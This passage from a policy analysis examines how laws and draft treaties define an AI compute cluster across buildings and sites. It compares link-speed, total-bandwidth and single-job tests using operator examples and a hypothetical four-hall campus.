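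A link that crosses a campus boundary uses the same equipment as a link of the same length inside it. A 2-kilometer transceiver works equally well if a public road runs between the two buildings. The operator may need permission to dig up the road or may have to lease fiber, but once the cable is in place, the chips on both sides can exchange data as they would within one campus.

The case for a physical boundary is strongest at the scale of a city. Somewhere between 10 and 100 kilometers, operators have to switch to coherent optics and deep-buffer equipment, and the fiber usually crosses land they don't own. These requirements make links more expensive, but large operators pay the cost. According to a repost of Meta's *10X Backbone*, the AI network between a single pair of sites has twice the capacity of the global backbone Meta spent ten years building.

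### How large sites are built

Operators spread clusters over several buildings mainly because no single building has enough power or space. Koley and Singh (2026) note in *How we evolved Google’s global and data center networks* that moving electricity is much harder than moving data over fiber. Google therefore puts data centers where power is available and divides AI work among them.

Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is the best documented example. Epoch AI describes a mix of weatherproof tents, colocation facilities and ordinary data center buildings along the full length of a business park. It estimates that the site has 471 megawatts of computing equipment and will exceed 1,000 megawatts in 2028. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes the whole site as one cluster.

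A layer of large deep-buffer switches, which Meta calls backend aggregation, joins the buildings. One example in the post has five buildings, each with its own connection to this layer. Connections into the layer are typically oversubscribed by 4.5:1. The layer also connects regions, Meta's term for groups of data centers, at 16 to 48 Pbit/s per pair.

The five buildings in Ardestani and colleagues' paper allow a rough estimate of bandwidth per chip. They hold 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 chips and will become part of a 1-gigawatt cluster. The paper doesn't name the cluster, but the description matches Prometheus. Each chip has 800 Gbit/s on the training network, for a total of 66.4 Pbit/s. With 4.5:1 oversubscription, 14.8 Pbit/s can enter the aggregation layer, or 178 Gbit/s per chip. This is close to the low end of Meta's range between regions, 16 Pbit/s, which would be 193 Gbit/s per chip.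 The high end would be 578 Gbit/s per chip, more than the chips could send into the layer at that ratio, so it probably applies to larger regions. Meta doesn't specify whether its range counts one direction or both.

A rule that treated each of these five buildings as a separate cluster would miss the whole group. Each building holds about 16,600 chips, so it would reach 10^20 OP/s on 16-bit numbers only if one GB200 were as fast as about six H100s. The five together reach it if a GB200 is as fast as 1.2 H100s. The true figure probably lies between two and three and a half, because Ardestani and colleagues say that a GB200 delivers twice as much performance per watt as an H100, and it draws up to 1,200 watts against the H100's 700.

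The power thresholds in the two American bills also give different results depending on whether they are applied to a hall, a building or all five buildings. One hall draws roughly 7.5 megawatts, which is below both the Senate bill's threshold of 20 megawatts and the Barragán bill's threshold of 50. Each building draws about 30 megawatts, which is above the Senate threshold but below the Barragán one. The five buildings together draw 150 megawatts, which is above both.

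**Google** says that its Virgo network follows a "campus-as-a-computer" philosophy. Google Cloud describes the 134,000 chips on one Virgo network as in "a single data center", but Koley and Singh say that Virgo can also extend across several data centers. Google publishes no separate figure for the links between buildings, so it is unclear whether the estimate of 350 or 700 Gbit/s per chip also holds between them.

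For the largest training runs, Google connects multiple sites through a different network, Jupiter, which also gives the chips access to storage and ordinary servers, according to *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026). A rule that counted only dedicated training networks would therefore treat Google's sites as separate clusters, even while they trained one model. Koley and Singh call a group of up to a million chips "a single logical cluster", but don't give the bandwidth between the sites.

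Microsoft's Fairwater data centers pack chips as close together as possible. The buildings have two stories, so racks can stand above one another and be connected with shorter cables. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that each Fairwater data center runs "a single, coherent cluster" with 800 Gbit/s per chip, and that the design can join hundreds of thousands of chips on one network.

The first two sites in what Microsoft calls its "superfactory" are in Wisconsin and near Atlanta, roughly 1,000 kilometers apart, so data takes at least 5 milliseconds to travel between them. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says dedicated fiber-optic cables connect them. Microsoft added more than 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year, but that total doesn't show the bandwidth between any two sites, which Microsoft has not published. Microsoft uses "cluster" only for a single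 site.

**Amazon's Project Rainier**, which the AI company Anthropic uses, had nearly 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips when it opened in 2025. Amazon calls it one "UltraCluster" spread across multiple data centers in the United States. But Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus* (2025) puts nearly 500,000 chips in seven buildings on one campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, or about 70,000 per building. Both accounts could be right if Amazon counts each building as a data center. Amazon uses the same networking technology within and between data centers, but gives no bandwidth for either.

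**The OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas**, uses a network that Oracle (2025) sells as Zettascale10. The network joins several data centers on a campus within a radius of two kilometers, which Oracle says keeps delays low. The 800 Gbit/s transceivers in NVIDIA's list also reach two kilometers, so switches near the center could connect to every building without coherent optics. Zettascale10 supports up to 800,000 chips, though Oracle doesn't say how many are in Abilene. An OpenAI vice president calls the site a "joint supercluster". Oracle promises "high GPU-to-GPU bandwidth" but gives no figure for the links between buildings.

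**xAI's Colossus** sites are in and around Memphis, Tennessee. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) describe the first site as a single coherent cluster of roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 chips and 30,000 GB200s. Colossus 2 opened with about 110,000 GB200s, according to a company filing that Epoch AI quotes, and has since grown to an estimated 946 megawatts.

Colossus 2 has buildings in Memphis, Tennessee, and just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Baxtel's *xAI* describes the Southaven building as a former warehouse, and the prospectus of SpaceX, xAI's parent company, lists it as part of the same cluster. If each state kept a register and counted only the machines on its own side, neither would record the cluster's full size. xAI has not published the bandwidth of the links between the buildings.

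| Site or network | Buildings | Chips | Published bandwidth between buildings or sites | Operator's term for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Prometheus | Many, including a probable group of five | 83,000 in the group of five | 16–48 Pbit/s between regions; about 178 Gbit/s per chip leaving a building (estimate) | Cluster |
| Google, Virgo | One or more data centers | 134,000 | No separate figure | Single fabric |
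| Google, several sites | Not stated | Up to 1 million | None | Single logical cluster |
| Microsoft, Fairwater | Two-story buildings at two sites | Design allows hundreds of thousands per site | None | Superfactory |
| Amazon, Project Rainier | Seven in Indiana in 2025 | Nearly 500,000 in 2025 | None | UltraCluster |
| OpenAI and Oracle, Abilene | Several within a 2 km radius | Up to 800,000 (product limit) | None | Supercluster |
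| xAI, Colossus 2 | Several, in two states | 110,000 at opening | None | Cluster |

Operators use "cluster" for anything from one building to sites in different parts of the country, so their labels don't show where a legal boundary should go. Published bandwidth figures don't show this either, because only Meta's are detailed enough to calculate each chip's share of the bandwidth between buildings.

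### Equipment for joining distant sites

Since 2025, three large makers of network equipment have introduced products for "scale-across" networking, their term for connecting separate data centers into one AI system. The figures below come from the makers and describe what the equipment can do, not what any customer has built.

Broadcom's Jericho4 is a switch chip with deep buffers. Its main new feature, the HyperPort, combines four 800 Gbit/s ports into one 3.2 Tbit/s port, according to The Next Platform's *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4*. Verdict reports that a system can have up to 36,000 HyperPorts and carry lossless RDMA traffic over more than 100 kilometers. Their combined capacity would be about 115 Pbit/s, more than twice the highest figure Meta gives for a pair of regions. Meta's aggregation layer uses the previous generation, Jericho3.

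A HyperPort would exceed a 1,000 Gbit/s cutoff if counted as one connection but not if counted as four, so a link-speed rule would need to specify whether to measure the combined port or its parts.

Cisco (2025) announced a competing router, the 8223, in October 2025. It handles 51.2 Tbit/s, equal to 64 ports of 800 Gbit/s. Cisco says its P200 chip allows networks of more than 3 exabits per second. That is the combined capacity of nearly 59,000 of these routers. Cisco argues that even good congestion control can't replace deep buffers, because traffic can shift suddenly when part of the network fails.

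NVIDIA says that Spectrum-XGS connects distant data centers using the same switches, network cards and software libraries as the company's networks within a data center. An inspector who found this equipment in a hall therefore couldn't tell from the model numbers whether the network ended in that hall or extended to another city.

Companies can also rent connections between sites. Koley and Singh describe a Google service that links a customer's own data centers, or those of other cloud companies, to Google's. The service uses 400 Gbit/s links, and its capacity grows in steps of 3.2 Tbit/s, up to petabits per second. A company could therefore connect chips in two places without owning the fiber or switches between them.

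The makers don't agree on where scale-across networking begins. NVIDIA applies the term to connections longer than 500 meters, while Broadcom slides (2026) apply it to connections of 1 to 100 kilometers. *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026) starts it at tens of kilometers and classes campus links of up to 10 kilometers as scale-out. A 5-kilometer cable between two buildings would therefore be a scale-out link within one cluster under the paper's definition, but a scale-across link between separate data centers under NVIDIA's and Broadcom's. A law that used the industry's terms to define a cluster would have to set the distance itself.

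## Rules that set a link-speed cutoff

In 2023 and 2024, a US executive order, a California bill and a proposed federal regulation used network speed to decide which machines belong to one cluster. Each counted machines together if fast enough networking "transitively connected" them, meaning directly or through a chain of other machines. None of the three is in force.

### The three texts

Section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 14110 required owners to report a cluster if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were transitively connected by "data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 OP/s for training AI. This test was a stopgap. The Secretary of Commerce was supposed to write permanent criteria, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then keep them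 up to date.

The order used the same test in section 4.2(c), which told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models that could help with cyberattacks. In the meantime, a model counted as one of these if it needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster that met the test. Whether a model counted as dangerous could therefore depend on the boundary of the cluster. If a customer rented all four halls of the model campus as one cluster and ran the chips at 40% of their peak rate, 10^26 operations would take about 24 days. On three halls, the same job would take about 32 days, but the model would not meet the criteria because the halls' combined capacity, 8.91 × 10^19 OP/s, would be too low.

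California's SB 1047 also used a 100 Gbit/s cutoff, but it did not require the machines to be at a single site. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists the bill as defunct. Its copy of the text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines a computing cluster as any transitively connected set of machines that has a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second and can train AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* quotes the same definition.

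In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its permanent criteria, raising the cutoff to 300 Gbit/s and, like California, dropping the single-site condition. In the Federal Register, the proposal's introduction refers to "networking of over 300 Gbit/s", while the regulation itself refers to "data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s". Law firms passed both versions on to their clients, with Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) quoting the regulation and Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* quoting the introduction.

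The bureau gave no reason for either change. It only asked for comments on its "updated collection parameters".

The bureau may have chosen 300 Gbit/s because of standard port speeds. Common ports run at 100, 200, 400 or 800 Gbit/s, so raising the cutoff from 100 to 300 affects only equipment that runs at 200. In a typical H100 server, the network cards used for training run at 400 Gbit/s and exceed both cutoffs, but the storage and management ports run at 200 and exceed only the lower one. The higher cutoff would therefore keep two clusters from counting as one just because they share such a storage network. It would also exclude many training networks built for the A100, the chip before the H100, because those servers commonly had 200 Gbit/s cards. Nothing in the proposal shows whether the bureau intended either effect.

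The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) set a deadline of October 11, 2024 for public comments. President Trump revoked the order three months later, and the bureau never finalized the rule.

| Text | Network | Single data center? | Capacity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Data center networking over 100 Gbit/s | Yes | 10^20 OP/s | Revoked in January 2025 |
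| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Data center networking over 100 Gbit/s | No | At least 10^20 OP/s | Defunct |
| Commerce proposal, introduction (2024) | Networking over 300 Gbit/s | No | Over 10^20 OP/s, without sparsity | Not made final |
| Commerce proposal, regulation (2024) | Data center networking over 300 Gbit/s | No | Over 10^20 OP/s, without sparsity | Not made final |

### Transitive connection as an algorithm

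"Transitively connected" describes a procedure that a computer can carry out on a map of the network:

1. Draw a dot for every machine.
2. Draw a line between two dots if the connection between those machines is faster than the cutoff.
3. Pick any dot and mark every dot that can be reached from it along the lines. These machines form one cluster.
4. Repeat from an unmarked dot until every dot belongs to a cluster.
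5. Add up the capacity of each cluster and compare it with the threshold.

In mathematics, the groups that result are the connected components of a graph. If machine i has capacity p(i) and the threshold is T, the rule covers a site when

the sum of p(i) over all machines in some component exceeds T.

The procedure puts each machine in exactly one cluster. A rule that required a direct connection between every pair of machines could put the same machine in two. If A connects to B and B connects to C, but A doesn't connect to C, then B would belong to one cluster with A and another with C, and the rule would need a way to choose between them.

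Two machines are in the same cluster if a path of any length joins them and every link on it is faster than the cutoff. Extra links between machines already in the same cluster don't change the result, so groups joined by one such link count as a single cluster, just as they would if joined by many. Joining n groups takes only n − 1 links, so three cables could merge four halls with 120,000 chips.

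Raising the cutoff only removes lines from the map, so clusters can split but can't merge. A regulator who thinks the register is missing large sites can therefore lower the cutoff without dropping any site already covered.

The legal texts leave some steps of the procedure open. The order covers a cluster that "has a set of machines" meeting the conditions, but it doesn't require the set to include every machine within reach. A group of 240,000 connected H100s contains many smaller groups above 10^20 OP/s, so its owner could argue for registering it as two clusters of 120,000. Step 3 prevents this by including every machine that the lines reach.

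The order's single-site condition adds another problem, because the order doesn't specify whether an inspector should remove everything outside the building before or after following the links. Two halls in one building might connect only through a switch in the building next door. They are separate clusters if the inspector removes the switch first, but if the inspector follows the links first, they are in the same cluster and remain so after the switch is removed.

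### The model campus at different cutoffs

Each hall of the model campus has 30,000 chips and a capacity of 2.97 × 10^19 OP/s. Suppose that links of at least 400 Gbit/s join all the servers within each hall, and that these cables run between the halls:

| Halls | Number of links | Speed of each link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1,000 | 800 Gbit/s | 800,000 Gbit/s |
| B and C | 1 | 400 Gbit/s | 400 Gbit/s |
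| C and D | 200 | 200 Gbit/s | 40,000 Gbit/s |

With a cutoff of 300 Gbit/s per link, A joins B and B joins C. None of the 200 links between C and D is fast enough, so D is a separate cluster. The cluster of A, B and C has 90,000 chips and a capacity of 8.91 × 10^19 OP/s, which is below the threshold of 10^20, so the owner has nothing to report. This is the result even though C can exchange 100 times as much data with D as with B.

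With a cutoff of 100 Gbit/s, every link qualifies, so the four halls form one cluster of 1.19 × 10^20 OP/s. The owner must report it. The result is the same at 300 Gbit/s if the rule adds up all the links between two halls.

| Cutoff for each link | Clusters | Capacity of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Below 200 Gbit/s | A, B, C and D together | 1.19 × 10^20 OP/s |
| 200 to just under 400 Gbit/s | A, B and C together; D alone | 8.91 × 10^19 OP/s |
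| 400 Gbit/s or more | Every server alone | 7.9 × 10^15 OP/s |

To train the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example together, two halls would have to exchange gradients at every training step. Each hall can add up its own gradients first, so only one 800 GB set has to cross in each direction. The arithmetic for one step takes about 6 seconds. The exchange would add 0.16 seconds over the links between C and D, which carry 5,000 GB per second, but 16 seconds over the single link between B and C, which carries 50 GB per second.

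Halls C and D could therefore train this model together at close to full speed. If B and C tried, their chips would be idle much of the time, unless the software exchanged gradients less often. On this measure the campus has two clusters, A with B and C with D, but no cutoff in the table produces that result, because any cutoff low enough to join C to D also joins B to C. A cutoff on the total bandwidth between halls would produce the two clusters if it were set anywhere from 400 to just under 40,000 Gbit/s.

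The campus can also cross the threshold without adding chips. Suppose new transceivers raise the speed of one of the links between C and D from 200 to 400 Gbit/s. At a cutoff of 300 Gbit/s, hall D joins the other three, and the largest cluster grows from 8.91 × 10^19 to 1.19 × 10^20 OP/s. Because the Commerce proposal also covered plans for the next six months, the owner might have had to notify the government before making this upgrade.

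A broken cable can instead split a cluster. At a cutoff of 100 Gbit/s, all four halls are one cluster, but if the cable between B and C breaks, the campus becomes two clusters of 5.94 × 10^19 OP/s each. None of the three texts specifies whether the owner could leave the campus out of a report filed before the repair.

### Ports, strands and totals

Each of the three definitions gives a speed for "networking" without specifying what to measure, and none uses the word "link". Companies would have had good reason to want this clarified, because failing to report under the Commerce proposal could have led to a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison, according to Mayer Brown.

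On the broadest reading, the 100 Gbit/s figure applies to the whole network. This would make the test almost meaningless. Ten ordinary servers with 25 Gbit/s cards can send a combined 250 Gbit/s, so even a small office server room would exceed the cutoff.

A very narrow reading would apply the figure to each strand of fiber, so two links of the same speed could get different results if they used different transceivers. In NVIDIA's 500-meter design for an 800 Gbit/s link, each strand carries 100 Gbit/s, which isn't "over 100", so the link would fail the order's test. In the 2-kilometer design, each strand carries 400 Gbit/s, so the link would pass both cutoffs.

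Measuring each port is more natural, since manufacturers list port speeds on their data sheets. But it works badly for networks with several parallel planes, such as Google's Virgo. If a chip's 800 Gbit/s connection is split into four ports, one for each plane, each port runs at only 200 Gbit/s. None of them would meet a 300 Gbit/s cutoff, so a hall with tens of thousands of chips would count as a collection of separate servers. If the connection were split into eight 100 Gbit/s ports, they would also fall below the lower cutoff. An operator might choose such a design for purely technical reasons, or to avoid the rule.

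A rule can avoid this problem by adding up the speeds of several links, but it must then specify which links to add. Suppose the 200 links between halls C and D run between 20 pairs of switches, with ten links per pair. Each pair shares 2,000 Gbit/s, so the halls count as connected at a cutoff of 300 Gbit/s. If the same 200 links run between 200 pairs of switches, each pair shares only 200 Gbit/s, and the halls count as separate. Adding every link between the two halls gives the same answer for both layouts, but the rule would first have to define a hall, so the network alone would no longer determine the boundary.

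The result also depends on whether an official counts a link's speed in one direction or both. If both count, the links between C and D pass the higher cutoff, and the campus is over the threshold.

The order's cutoff of 100 Gbit/s is also awkward because it is a standard port speed. A port sold as 100 Gbit/s isn't "over 100" by its label, but a common type of 100 Gbit/s Ethernet sends 103.125 Gbit/s down the cable because it adds bits that help the receiver read the signal. If those bits were counted, the port would exceed the cutoff. A cutoff of 300 Gbit/s avoids this dispute because no common port runs at close to that speed.

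### Machines, chips and switches

Servers in most large clusters connect to one another through switches, so the definition has to count switches as well as servers. If it counted only servers as machines and only direct cables as connections, almost every server in the world's largest AI sites would be a separate cluster.

One method is to treat each switch as a machine that adds no computing capacity but can be part of a path. The single link between B and C then joins everything on either side, even though all 30,000 chips in hall C share it. If they all used it at once, each would get about 13 megabits per second, less than many home internet connections.

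The other method treats the switches as part of the connection and measures how much bandwidth each chip gets when all the chips send data at once. This would exclude the link between B and C, but it would also split clusters that operators already use for training. In the cluster that Meta built for Llama 3, each chip's share across the top layer of switches is 57 Gbit/s, which is below both cutoffs, so its eight groups of chips would count as eight separate clusters. In Meta's later network for more than 100,000 chips, the estimated share between zones is 143 Gbit/s, so the zones would be one cluster at a cutoff of 100 Gbit/s but separate clusters at 300.

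The texts also don't specify whether a "machine" is a chip, a server or a rack. This matters most in a rail-only network. Suppose a single rail-only network joins all 120,000 H100s on the model campus. Its eight rails connect to each other only inside the servers, over NVLink, whose individual links run at 200 Gbit/s.

If "machine" means a server, all eight rails connect to the same machines, so the campus is one cluster of 1.19 × 10^20 OP/s. If it means a chip and the cutoff is 300 Gbit/s per link, NVLink doesn't qualify. The campus is then eight clusters of 15,000 chips, each with about 1.5 × 10^19 OP/s, and the owner has nothing to report. If the cutoff is 100 Gbit/s per link, NVLink qualifies and the campus is one cluster under either definition.

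Computers without AI chips can also link the parts of a cluster. The texts measure capacity "for training AI", or require that the machines be able to train it, but they don't require every machine along the path to contain an AI chip. A storage server with two fast ports could therefore join two otherwise unconnected groups of AI servers into one cluster.

### Which networks count

The order, the California bill and the text of the Commerce regulation all refer to "data center networking", but none defines it. The Commerce proposal does define "company", "training" and "United States".

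The phrase could mean the kind of networking equipment found in data centers, which would include storage networks and perhaps NVLink, although an owner could argue that NVLink is part of the server. It could also mean networking within a data center. The Commerce regulation would then still have a kind of single-site condition, because a cable between two cities wouldn't count.

The introduction to the proposal refers simply to "networking", which would include such a cable. The difference could matter for Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and near Atlanta. If any link between them runs at 400 Gbit/s, they are one cluster under the introduction's wording, but Microsoft could argue that they are two under the regulation's wording.

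Normally only the text of a regulation is binding, but lawyers and courts often use the introduction to interpret it. The introduction could support the argument that the bureau meant to include connections between sites, since it dropped the order's requirement for a single data center. The words "data center" in the regulation would support the opposite argument.

### How one link can merge unrelated sites

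Statisticians use the same procedure, called single-linkage clustering, to sort data into groups. It has a well-known weakness called "chaining", in which one point between two distant groups can merge them, even if no other member of one group is close to any member of the other. In a computer network, a single cable can merge two groups of machines in this way.

Suppose two unrelated companies each own 60,000 H100s, one in Ohio and the other in Texas. Each has a capacity of 5.94 × 10^19 OP/s, which is below the threshold. Both rent a 400 Gbit/s connection to the same cloud company. If the cutoff is 300 Gbit/s and a cluster doesn't have to be at a single site, a chain of qualifying links connects Ohio to Texas through the cloud company's network. The two companies' chips then count as one cluster, even though the companies may never have exchanged any data. The cluster's capacity is 1.19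 × 10^20 OP/s, plus that of any AI chips the cloud company has on the same network.

The chain could extend further, because internet carriers also use links of 400 Gbit/s and more between their largest routers. If those routers count as machines, a literal reading of the introduction would put much of the world's AI hardware in one cluster. The bureau expected its thresholds to cover 15 companies at most, so it can't have intended this reading. But the only thing in the proposal that could rule it out is the undefined phrase "data center networking" in the regulation.

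Raising the cutoff wouldn't solve the problem, because links within a hall and links between cities can both run at 400 or 800 Gbit/s. A cutoff high enough to exclude the long links would also exclude many of the short ones. The two kinds of link differ mainly in number, since a hall has thousands and a rented connection between cities may have only one.

The order's single-site condition prevents these mergers, because a chain can't add machines outside the data center. But if each building counts as a separate data center, the condition also splits clusters that operators deliberately spread over several buildings, such as Meta's group of five. The California bill and the Commerce proposal removed the condition, which allowed such a group to count as one cluster but also removed the only firm limit on how far a chain could extend.

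The merged companies would also have to work out which of them should report. The order and the Commerce proposal applied to those who acquire, develop or possess a cluster, and neither specified whether owning part of one is enough. If it is, the company in Ohio would have to report the "total computing power" of a cluster that is mostly in other people's buildings, and it would have no way to find out that figure.

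### Comments on the network criterion

The available comments on the Commerce proposal contain little about the network. SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) and the comments from two other trade groups, CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), don't mention the new cutoff or the missing single-site condition. The Chamber complained that the proposal wasn't specific enough to follow, but its example was whether companies had to report the same cluster again every quarter.

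The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, recommended a national registry of large groups of AI chips in its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). It defined a large group using the order's older wording, with a single data center and a cutoff of 100 Gbit/s, instead of the wording in the proposal it was commenting on. It gave no reason for this choice.

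The institute did question the capacity threshold. It calculated that a cluster of 10^20 OP/s could perform 10^26 operations in 11 days, and suggested that 10^19 might be a better threshold, because a cluster of that size could do the same work in roughly a quarter of a year. Each hall on the model campus would then be above the threshold by itself, so the owner would have to report all 120,000 chips at either cutoff. The cables between the halls would affect only whether the register listed the chips as one cluster or several.

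## Tests of total bandwidth and of the ability to run one job

A cutoff for individual links ignores how many links there are. On the model campus, it therefore counted two halls that share one fast cable as one cluster, and two halls that share 200 slower cables as separate clusters. A rule can avoid this mistake by adding up the bandwidth of all the links between two groups of machines, or by disregarding the links and testing whether the machines could work on one job. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses both tests in a single definition. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

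### The 25 Gbit/s test

The draft agreement would require states to declare every "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips with a combined capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their servers exceeds 25 Gbit/s, or if someone has networked them to perform workloads together. One of the draft's examples is three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. Two servers hold exactly 16 chips, which does not exceed the threshold, so adding the third creates a covered cluster even if no cable connects it to the others.

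The drafters give two reasons for choosing 25 Gbit/s. Internet connections outside data centers are slower than that, so ordinary people shouldn't break the rule by accident. The figure is also low enough to make it hard to train one model across several sets of chips that each fall below the threshold.

Alongside the limit of 16 chips, the draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and put runs above 10^22 under monitoring. By its calculation, 16 H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. The bandwidth cutoff is meant to keep small sets of chips from pooling their capacity to get there sooner.

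The cutoff matters only for chips in different places. Each hall of the model campus has 1,875 times the threshold capacity in one place, so the state would have to declare all four halls regardless of the cables between them. Taken literally, the cutoff would merge a great many data centers, since two of them can easily have more than 25 Gbit/s between them. This does little harm when the threshold is so low that nearly every data center with AI chips has to register anyway. With a threshold of 10^20 OP/s, about 6,300 times higher, the same cutoff would also cover sites too small to be declared on their own.

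The draft defines total bandwidth as "the sum of bandwidth between distinct hosts/chassis", but it doesn't specify which hosts to include. Suppose 26 people each have a computer with one H100-class chip and a home internet line of 1 Gbit/s. If an official adds up all the lines, the total is 26 Gbit/s and the group exceeds the cutoff. If the official measures each pair of homes separately, none has more than 1 Gbit/s. Measuring pairs fits the drafters' wish to leave ordinary people alone, but adding up all the lines is closer to the wording.

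The draft also leaves open whether to count bandwidth in one direction or both. A drafter can settle this easily. For example, a British export-control entry on equipment for joining computers sets its limit at a "unidirectional" rate of 2 GB/s per link.

### The memory limit

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced an amendment to the definition in April 2026. A set of chips now also exceeds the limit if its accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to the AI chips) totals more than 1,280 GB, the equivalent of 16 H100s at 80 GB each.

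The amendment makes no difference for H100s, because the seventeenth chip crosses both limits. It matters for chips with more memory for the same computing speed, such as NVIDIA's H200, which matches the H100's peak speed but has 141 GB of memory. Sixteen H200s stay within the original limit, but ten exceed the new one.

MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and require five times as many separate sites. These figures are rough because they depend on a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to untried scales. The related treaty text at If Anyone Builds It has the original definition, without the memory limit.

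MIRI left the cutoff at 25 Gbit/s and tightened the size limit instead. An inspector can check memory by counting chips and looking up a data sheet, but bandwidth between sites is harder to verify. Lowering the cutoff would also have brought it closer to the speed of an ordinary home connection.

### What one job needs between two halls

How much bandwidth do two large halls need to train one model? Suppose they use data parallelism and, as in the earlier example, each hall sends one complete set of gradients to the other per step.

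Take a model with a trillion parameters, gradients of 2 bytes (16 bits) each, and one exchange in every 10-second training step. Then

bandwidth each way = parameters × bits per gradient ÷ seconds per step

= 10^12 × 16 ÷ 10 = 1.6 × 10^12 bits per second, or 1.6 Tbit/s.

Four links of 400 Gbit/s can carry that. The University of Tsukuba's *Sirius (PACS12.0)* (2025) describes a small supercomputer whose servers each hold four AI chips, with one 400 Gbit/s network card per chip. Each server has as much network bandwidth as the two halls would need between them.

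In a hall of 30,000 chips, each with a 400 Gbit/s network card, the cards have a total bandwidth of 12 million Gbit/s, 7,500 times what the job needs between halls.

The figure of 1.6 Tbit/s is a minimum under favorable assumptions. The links must run at their full rated speed, with no lost packets and no other traffic. The software must also spread the exchange over the whole 10 seconds while the chips keep computing. The table shows the effect of changing these or other assumptions.

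| Assumptions | Bandwidth each way | 400 Gbit/s links | One hall's card bandwidth divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.6 Tbit/s | 4 | 7,500 |
| Gradients of 4 bytes | 3.2 Tbit/s | 8 | 3,750 |
| Step of 1 second | 16 Tbit/s | 40 | 750 |
| Exchange must finish in 0.5 seconds | 32 Tbit/s | 80 | 375 |
| 4-byte gradients, 1-second step, exchange in 0.05 seconds | 640 Tbit/s | 1,600 | 19 |

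A 1-second step is realistic for some mixture-of-experts models. If each token uses only a tenth of the parameters, the arithmetic takes about a tenth of the time, but the halls still have to exchange gradients for all trillion parameters. The fourth row covers software that can't overlap the exchange with computing, so the chips sit idle during the exchange. The last row combines all the unfavorable assumptions and still needs only about 5% of the bandwidth at one hall's cards.

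The size of the model matters less than it seems. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If each token uses every parameter, a model twice as large has twice as many gradients to send, but each step also takes twice as long, so the required bandwidth stays the same. With 2-byte gradients,

bandwidth each way = (16 ÷ 6) × operations per second ÷ tokens per step.

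Two halls of 30,000 H100s each, running at 40% of their peak rate, perform 2.4 × 10^19 operations per second. In 10 seconds they can process about 40 million tokens with a trillion-parameter model, and the formula again gives a required bandwidth of 1.6 Tbit/s. Twice as many chips working on the same number of tokens per step would need twice the bandwidth, because each step would take half as long.

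### Choosing a cutoff

A regulator that set the cutoff at a modest fraction of the bandwidth inside a hall would miss halls that can train together. Even 1% of the 12 million Gbit/s is 120 Tbit/s, 75 times what the job needs in the basic case.

A cutoff based on what the job needs, 1.6 Tbit/s, causes the opposite problem, because many connections unrelated to training are faster than that. A hall with 3,750 H100 servers, each with 200 Gbit/s for storage and management, has 750 Tbit/s on those networks alone. Google's service for linking a customer's data centers to its own grows in steps of 3.2 Tbit/s, twice what the job needs. A connection that meets the cutoff would show that two halls could train together, but not that anyone intended them to.

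The 25 Gbit/s cutoff in MIRI's draft is 64 times lower still. At that speed, one exchange between the two halls would take 640 seconds, compared with 10 seconds of computing, so halls that exchanged gradients at every step would be idle almost all the time. However, training methods that need little communication lower the bandwidth required. A cutoff of 25 Gbit/s is easier to defend for small clusters, because they compute more slowly and so exchange gradients less often.

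Operators that build for joint training install far more bandwidth than the minimum it requires. Meta's lower figure for a pair of regions, 16 Pbit/s, is 10,000 times the 1.6 Tbit/s in the example. The extra bandwidth lets an exchange finish quickly, leaves room for several jobs at once and allows for failed links. A cutoff of 1 Pbit/s would identify sites like Meta's, whose owners clearly meant them to work together, but an owner could still train across two halls with a few dozen links and stay below it.

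On the model campus, 1.6 Tbit/s is one of the total-bandwidth cutoffs that join A to B and C to D but keep the two pairs apart.

### Bandwidth per unit of capacity

A fixed threshold for total bandwidth suits only one size of cluster. Dividing bandwidth by computing capacity corrects for this because, in the formula for one job, the required bandwidth rises in proportion to operations per second.

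One version looks for the weakest cut, as bisection bandwidth does, but allows the two sides to be unequal. For every way of dividing a set of machines into two parts, calculate

r = bandwidth across the cut ÷ capacity of the smaller part.

The machines form one cluster if r exceeds the cutoff for every possible division. If a division fails, the official splits the set there and repeats the test on each part.

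Four halls can be divided into two parts in seven ways. On the model campus, each chip is one H100-equivalent, and three of the cuts are:

| Cut | Bandwidth across it | H100-equivalents on the smaller side | r, per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A from B, C and D | 800,000 Gbit/s | 30,000 | 26.7 Gbit/s |
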